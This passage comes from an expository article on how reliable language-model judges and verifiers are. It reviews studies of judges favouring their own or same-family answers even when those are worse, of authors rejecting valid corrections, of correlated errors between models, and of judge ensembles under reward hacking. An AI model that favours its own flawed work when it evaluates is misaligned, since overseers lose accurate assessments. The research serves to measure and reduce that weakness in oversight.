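Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs, and concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. That percentage makes the bias look smaller than it is. The raw measure counts every vote for a worse answer, so a judge that tossed a coin would start at 50% without favouring anyone. The excess in points is a better guide, and it changes the picture of which models have the bias. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on the open-ended questions from *Beyond the Surface*:

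| Parameters | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge in *Beyond the Surface* votes roughly at random, which would explain its score of 41.7 points. Its answers are nearly always worse than those of a 70-billion-parameter model, but a judge that guesses still picks its own answer about half the time. Larger judges vote for their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those votes looks like real self-preference.

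The excess also depends on the task. It was statistically significant for seven of eleven judges on the knowledge questions but for only two of eleven in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparisons of Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better, and found a negative excess. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries.

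Any preference that remains after the control may still not be favouritism. A judge that works through a problem again may repeat its original mistake, then pick its own answer because it matches the new result. Roytburg and colleagues partly checked for this by using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though noisier.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality in another way, by comparing only answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers then measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include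 its answers. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased, which agrees with the pattern in the table. However, the matching is rough, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average on the same answer, more than twice the margin for counting two answers as equal.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes judges less likely to favour their own output. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and fewer still when developers had trained them to reason at length. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning, and self-preference in the Qwen models seemed to increase. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by prompting the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time.

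### Favouring a whole family

Replacing a judge with another model from the same developer may not remove the bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had trained annotators rate 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same nine models rate them too. They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, reads

**Judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is by another model in its family)**

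Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is the self-preference bias and λ is the family bias. For example, if β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the baseline is zero, the judge gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if it did not.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own answers, by roughly 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is about the gap between the two models' scores, so the bias could determine which ranks higher. All the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family. The Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The regression assumes that people and judges share any other biases, such as a preference for a certain style. If they don't, it could count some of a judge's preference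 for that style as self-preference.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so model family may not be the only similarity that affects their judgements.

The direction of the bias can also change with the test. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from other judges. On one benchmark, GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the others did, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. In *Play Favorites*, however, GPT-4o had overrated itself relative to human raters. The two GPT-4o results don't strictly contradict each other, because the other judges' average is not a measure of true quality. But a developer can't assume that a bias measured on one task will carry over to another.

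### Disguising the author, or naming one

If judges go by style, changing the style should weaken the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges chose the right answer more often. In a follow-up test, Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and three other judges gained about 3 points each. Human raters found no difference in quality, so the edits had not simply made the answers worse. The judges were also much less sensitive to the same edits when comparing two other models' answers.

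A more thorough disguise increased harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have favoured their own answers for their content. A disguise therefore can't remove the whole bias, because a judge that produced a wrong answer can still favour that answer when it is reworded. Swapping in synonyms has a drawback too, because it makes a judge less likely to pick its own answer when that answer is right, and three of nine judges became slightly less accurate overall.

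Naming an author can also create a bias where there was none. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) excluded writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's sets on a seven-point scale. The choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the right model half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

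Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The remaining gap was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but was not significant when the analysis let the bias vary from judge to judge.

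The researchers then labelled each set as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher, and the set's true source made no significant difference. Six judges raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. In a repeat with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

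Effects of this size are consistent with the small shifts Khullar and colleagues saw when they changed the stated author of a code patch. Still, leaving the author's name out of a review prompt takes no extra work.

### Do authors reject good corrections?

None of these judges had to decide whether to accept a change to its own work. In GitHub's arrangement, the author decides what to do with the critic's advice, so it could reject good corrections. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether this happens.

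The researchers used prompts with rules that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a certain word. Models wrote drafts, and the program picked out those that broke a rule. For each of these, the researchers generated small edits and kept one that, according to the program, fixed a broken rule without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft neither found the flaw nor wrote the fix. It only had to accept or reject the edit, which it did in the same conversation where it had written the draft. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation. Neither model knew that a program had checked the edit, and each made the decision three times.

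The main test covered 85 drafts by four models. Authors rejected 15.3% of the good fixes and the fresh models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Authors were slightly more willing than the fresh models to accept corrections to their own work, though the difference could be due to chance.

| Author | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh models | Gap |
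|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 points |
| **All** | **85** | **15.3%** | **20.4%** | **−5.1 points** |

Two smaller pilots also found no clear difference. In the first, one model accepted 44.3% of fixes when the draft was described as its own and 43.5% of the same fixes when it was described as another model's. Acceptance was low mainly because each draft came with several near-identical fixes, many of which were rejected as redundant. The second pilot used one fix for each of 27 drafts. The models that had written the drafts accepted 84.0% of the fixes, as did fresh models.

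The main weakness is the choice of comparison models. All four author models rejected fixes at nearly the same rate, while the comparison models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Both the individual gaps and the overall gap therefore mostly reflect how strict the comparison models were. If all of them had been as lenient as those that judged GPT-4o mini's drafts, the author models would have looked more resistant to fixes than the comparison models. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft. It would also be useful to add a fresh instance of the author model, as in Song's experiments.

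When authors did reject a good fix, in 38 of 39 cases they objected that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, such as the rhyme scheme of a limerick. Some of these objections may have been correct, because the program checked only the stated rules. GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the authors, classified the objections.

The test also covered only mid-tier models and simple rules. Guey and Bougault avoided the strongest models because those models break too few of the rules, and the test required no judgement about style, argument or factual accuracy. The models never saw a harmful edit, so the results could help estimate how many good fixes an author's veto would block, but not how much correct work it would protect. Guey and Bougault cite earlier research in which models resisted correct feedback from outside, but that resistance was not specific to the models' own drafts.

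A developer has some reason not to let the author or other models in its family choose between two versions when no test can show which is better. Several studies that measured quality independently found that some judges favour their own answers even when those are worse, though researchers dispute the size of the effect and it disappears in some settings. No comparable evidence supports taking the final decision away from the author when a program can verify the edits.

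## Does a checker from another model family catch more?

If a judge favours its own wrong answers even in a new conversation, a model from another family may catch more of them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems as an author and labelled answers correct or incorrect as a verifier. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, but no model used that reasoning to repair an answer, so the study covers only finding flaws.

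### From two error rates to a gain

A verifier's true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues combine these with the author's accuracy:

**Verifier gain = verifier's precision − author's accuracy**

Suppose an author model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 54/66, or about 82%. The gain over the author's 60% accuracy is about 22 percentage points.

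This figure estimates the gain from asking the author for new answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain depends on the author as well as the verifier. With the same two acceptance rates, it is 26 points for an author that is right 30% of the time but 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes unlimited attempts. A stricter verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same precision, and therefore the same gain of 22 points. But about half the time, it would reject all of the first ten answers. If the system then kept the last answer, the real gain would be about 10 points. When Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 12 of their smaller models, the formula predicted the actual gains better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

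Resampling doesn't help with problems the author can never solve. If the 60 right answers in the example came from problems the author always solves, and the 40 wrong ones from problems it never solves, resampling would not raise accuracy at all, but the formula would still give a gain of 22 points. Verifier gain is therefore better for comparing verifiers than for forecasting a system's accuracy.

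### Self, same family and other families

Lu and colleagues' main comparison used 21 models from four families, which they label Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Nine benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Each verifier checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, which avoids the leniency Khullar and colleagues found when the work appears in the judge's own earlier turn.

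Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems also labelled answers more accurately in all three settings. However, stronger models accepted wrong answers from themselves or their family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

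Training models to reason made them more useful for checking other families' answers but reduced what they gained from checking their own. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which had not had this training. The trained models solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. They gained less from checking themselves partly because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix. A similar effect can't explain why they became more useful as verifiers for other families, because the models they checked were nearly the same as before.

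Lu and colleagues also tested whether similarity between the author and verifier matters. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and measured how closely two models' embeddings matched on the same problems. Across 108 cross-family pairings of the 12 smaller models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. A different measure, based on how predictable the author's text was to the verifier, showed a similar pattern.

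Models that write similar text may not make the same mistakes, so shared mistakes have to be measured separately. The correlation could also partly reflect ability, because a weak model's muddled solution looks unlike a strong verifier's and is easy to reject.

The cross-family average also includes pairs of models that are more closely related than their family names suggest. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, and three of the four families share some Qwen ancestry.

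### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer, so another check adds little. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. But such a phrase doesn't show that the model made a useful check.

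*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what such checks achieve in eight reasoning models solving mathematics problems, including two models that Lu and colleagues also used. It identified each point where a model reached an answer but kept reasoning. More than 90% of these further passages either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last. Spontaneous checks therefore don't seem to have already fixed many errors that a requested check could have fixed. The models may miss the same errors whether or not someone asks them to check, although this analysis leaves out any checking before the first answer.

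Another explanation is that strong authors make errors that are hard for any verifier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak authors often contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had found the same pattern with older Llama and Qwen models, where verification helped more as the verifier's size and training increased, but less as the author's did.

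This makes the results of Lu and colleagues harder to apply. When a strong model checks its own work, all the errors come from a strong model, but its cross-family average also includes errors from weak models, which are easier to catch. The averages therefore show that strong models are useful for checking other families, but not that a model from another family would catch more of a strong model's errors than the strong model itself would.

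An experiment on medical images comes closer to answering that question. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about the images, then had every model judge the wrong answers from all six. The models judged the answers in new conversations, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis allowed for some models being more lenient judges than others and for some models' errors being easier to accept.

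All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Shared reasoning failures probably explain much of this. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing the original wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. The study supports using a different model as the checker, but doesn't show whether that model must come from a different family.

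### What happens with newer models

With frontier models, the verifier's ability can matter more than its independence. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used medical images. Four models wrote answers, and each also served as a verifier. The verifier answered probing questions about the image and the proposed answer, and a fitted formula turned the results into a risk score. No model repaired the answers. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

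| Verifier | Checking its own answers | Checking all four models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 |

Replacing self-verification with GPT-5.4 raised the overall AUROC from 0.726 to 0.821. But GPT-5.4 was the best verifier of every model's answers, including its own, so having any of the other three families check GPT-5.4's answers made detection worse. GPT-5.4 did about as well on its own answers as on Gemini's, where its AUROC was 0.799.

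The advantage of an outside verifier also depended on the method. Zhou, Li and colleagues tried a simpler method, SelfCheck, which tests whether an answer agrees with newly sampled answers. With SelfCheck, replacing self-verification with GPT-5.4 raised the overall score only from 0.650 to 0.662, and it lowered the score for Claude's answers from 0.661 to 0.612.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the choice of author from the choice of verifier more cleanly. In its main tests, an author model answered each question about a long video eight times, and a verifier watched the video and picked one of the answers. The simplest alternative is a majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no verifier. In one test, Qwen3.5-27B and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 each picked from their own answers and from the other's. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with the majority vote.

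| Author of the answers | Qwen3.5-27B picks | Muse Spark 1.1 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.05 points | +2.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.00 points | +0.8 points |

The vote was about 59% accurate on both Muse's and Qwen's answers, so neither set left much more room for improvement than the other. Muse, the stronger verifier, improved on the vote more when it checked Qwen's answers than when it checked its own, which fits the case for using a different model as the checker. Qwen did not improve on the vote with either set. Phi-3.5-Vision, a weak verifier from a third family, picked answers from Qwen's set that were 7.1 points less accurate than the vote.

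A verifier that improves on the vote may still be more accurate when it answers the questions itself. On another set of video questions, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points when it picked from Qwen's answers, and did another 1.1 points better when it answered without seeing them. Where the vote was already above about 87% accuracy, no verifier improved on it, not even GPT-5.6 Sol.

A panel of models from different families can also help choose an answer without checking the candidates. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. Each panel member solved the problem without seeing those answers, and the most common result became the panel's choice. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the choice was right 30.0% of the time when a single model scored its own candidates, 36.7% with a majority vote and 56.7% with the panel. This supports asking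 several models to solve a problem, rather than asking another model to criticise a draft.

### Getting more from the same model

Changing the verifier's instructions can also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) took proofs of competition problems, already graded by human experts, and had models label them as sound or flawed. Across all the proofs and prompts, Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected) of 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 87.7%.

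Naik and colleagues then asked each small model for 12 judgements on each proof. Five used the same general prompt, and the other seven used different ones, such as a prompt to check each step or to look for misused theorems. The system accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 judgements were positive. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models. The small model could therefore find many of the errors with the right instructions, though this took 12 calls per proof instead of one.

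*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model might catch its own errors. When verifying, it can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, or look up evidence it didn't consult when writing the answer. Jin and colleagues tested a similar idea by having the same model look for one visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. The model then withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the right ones.

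### Some tasks are easier to check than to solve

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verification helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT. In a 3SAT puzzle, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding them may mean trying many combinations, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting the values into each condition. A completed Sudoku grid is also easier to check than to produce.

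Factual questions have no such shortcut, because a model that doesn't know the right answer to a chemistry question will usually need the missing fact to judge another model's answer. A matrix product is also hard to check without redoing most of the multiplication. These results are consistent with the exception Kamoi and colleagues made for tasks where checking is unusually easy.

A shortcut for checking an answer helps only if the verifier uses it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which led them to reject correct answers when their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

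The task may also affect which model makes the better reviewer. In Song's matched comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4 as critics of Claude's work, Claude had an F1 of 40.7% on code, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 40.7% to Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they don't support a rule that an outside model is always better.

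Outside reviewers can also have their own gaps in knowledge. A keyword search of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models suggested that 136 were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

### From choosing an answer to repairing one

Lu and colleagues model a procedure in which the AI that wrote an answer starts again if a verifier rejects it. In a repair pipeline, the benefit of the verifier also depends on the model that fixes the answer.

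The verifier in the worked example flags 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. By the earlier formula for net gain, if a fixer repairs half of the flagged wrong drafts and breaks 40% of the flagged correct ones, accuracy rises by 11.6 points rather than 22. To gain 22 points at the same breakage rate, the fixer would have to repair about 87% of the flagged wrong drafts.

Accepting a wrong draft is worse, because it may never be revised. Jin and colleagues had each model answer questions, then verify and revise its own answers, over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up accepted but still wrong, while 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

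Switching to a verifier from another model family can replace one error, accepting flawed work, with another, rejecting sound work. In the repair loops studied in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of flawed plans, while Llama-3-8B rejected sound plans far more often than the calibration method estimated. A developer choosing between such verifiers needs both error rates, measured on drafts from the model whose work the verifier will check.

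## How independent are the mistakes of different models?

A second model helps most when it would not have made the first model's mistake. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were, but a critic's usefulness depends more on how often both models are wrong on the same question. Researchers usually measure this by giving many models the same questions to answer or the same answers to judge, without any critique or repair step.

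Suppose an author gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, and the critic would also get 20 wrong if it did them itself. If their mistakes were independent, the critic would share only 4 of the author's 20 errors and would know the right answer to the other 16. More generally,

**P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent models. If ρ is 0.5, both models are wrong on 12 tasks, and the critic is right on only 8 of the 20 tasks that the author got wrong.

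The calculation assumes that a model reviews work by doing the task again. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers often work this way, but a critic can sometimes recognise an error it would have made itself, so the overlap in mistakes does not strictly limit what it can catch.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. The reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

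Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. 23 of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

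The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's precision is limited. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers handled only one of these cases. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

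Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more of these failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In the most common fault, programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different coding tool made little difference. Among the programs with any failures, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

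Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against mistakes that only one program made, but much less against mistakes that many programs shared.

### A measure of shared mistakes

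Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and agree on 80% of them. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and on a third of those they would pick the same one of the three wrong options, which adds 0.013. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.653, and CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models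 agree no more than independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options don't count as complete opposites. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement because both models were wrong.

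That choice has a consequence for splitting diagnosis from remedy. The same CAPA can describe two very different critics. Both columns below fit the example of two models with 80% accuracy and 80% agreement:

| Per 100 questions | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Author and critic both right | 70 | 80 |
| Only the author right | 10 | 0 |
| Only the critic right | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 0 |
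| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 20 |
| **CAPA** | **0.42** | **0.42** |

Suppose each critic objects whenever its own answer differs from the author's. Critic A catches 10 of the author's 20 errors and can correct all 10, but it also objects to 10 right answers. Critic B catches all 20 errors with no false alarms, but its own answers to those 20 questions are also wrong, so it can't correct any of them. Real pairs of models will fall between these extremes, so a developer needs to know how often the critic is right when the author is wrong, as well as how similar the two models are.

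### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84.

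Accuracy could explain much of that figure, because an accurate model resembles an accurate judge and also deserves a higher score. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and tended to be higher for smaller ones. As with self-preference bias, shared mistakes could explain some of the remaining correlation without any favouritism.

The researchers then compared 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and measuring each one's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the rise. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not carry over to long pieces of writing or code.

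*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in more than 350 models with a simpler measure: how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, their wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

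Some of this agreement may be on correct answers. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, some of which have wrong answer labels. If two models both answered one of these questions correctly, they would be counted as sharing a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to see which characteristics of a pair predict agreement on wrong answers. The table gives the change in the agreement rate, in percentage points:

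| Characteristic of the pair | HELM (71 models) | HuggingFace (349 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not included | +7.6 |
| First model's accuracy one standard deviation higher | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| Second model's accuracy one standard deviation higher | +5.4 | +1.3 |
| Further effect when both are one standard deviation higher | +2.6 | +2.3 |

On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models do. Being from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, by contrast, a shared company and architecture together add 14.2 points, while higher accuracy in both models adds 5.0.

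A developer choosing between commercial models is probably closer to the HELM case, because many of HELM's models are proprietary, while HuggingFace's are open. If so, a critic from a different vendor is less independent than the developer might expect. For example, GitHub pairs GPT with Claude, and because both are strong models, they may share many of their remaining mistakes. A different vendor is still slightly better than the same one on average, but there are exceptions. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

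The agreement rate does not show how many errors two models share. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so a strong pair may be wrong together less often than a weak pair, even if its mistakes are more alike. A developer choosing a critic still has to test each candidate on the author's drafts.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If one critic may share the author's mistakes, a developer might use several. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

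**Effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Answers were scored against the most common answer from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the 94% expected from independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best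 single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli picked the best judge after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose one beforehand might do worse than the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel that beat every one of its members, although its 21 judge configurations for labelling product data were worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Model family mattered more there, with an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

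With newer models, the overlap can be even larger. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
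| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The first panel's three models come from three companies, yet their errors overlap the most. Across all six frontier models, the error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small models left the average correlation almost unchanged, though this adjustment would not account for items that only strong models get wrong.

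The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding the small models made the panel's mistakes more independent, but its vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, all eleven models together were more accurate (71.3%) than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (68.0%).

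These figures allow a rough estimate of what each kind of model would contribute as a critic. Suppose a frontier judge that is 92% accurate gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 80 are wrong, and a second judge reviews them by making the same comparison itself. By the formula for P(both wrong):

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge (92% accurate, ρ = 0.56) | about 32 of 80 | about 32 of 920 |
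| Small open-weight judge (66% accurate, ρ = 0.07) | about 44 of 80 | about 304 of 920 |

The small judge catches more of the errors than the frontier reviewer because its mistakes are more independent, but it also raises more than nine times as many false alarms. A system that followed every objection would end up with as many correct verdicts as before with the frontier reviewer, and about 260 fewer with the small judge. Even an independent critic is useful only if the fixer, the author or a test can separate its good objections from its bad ones.

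Agreement among the judges can't fill that role. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent, the error of the average score from J judges has

**Variance = variance of the shared part + (variance of each judge's own part) / J**

Adding judges reduces only the errors specific to each judge. The judges' disagreement also depends only on these errors, so it gives no sign of any error they share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores look exactly like those of unbiased judges rating an answer that is two points better. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside signal, such as a test or a human check. The problem grows when a system generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, because this favours answers that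 all the judges overrate.

### Judges of a different design

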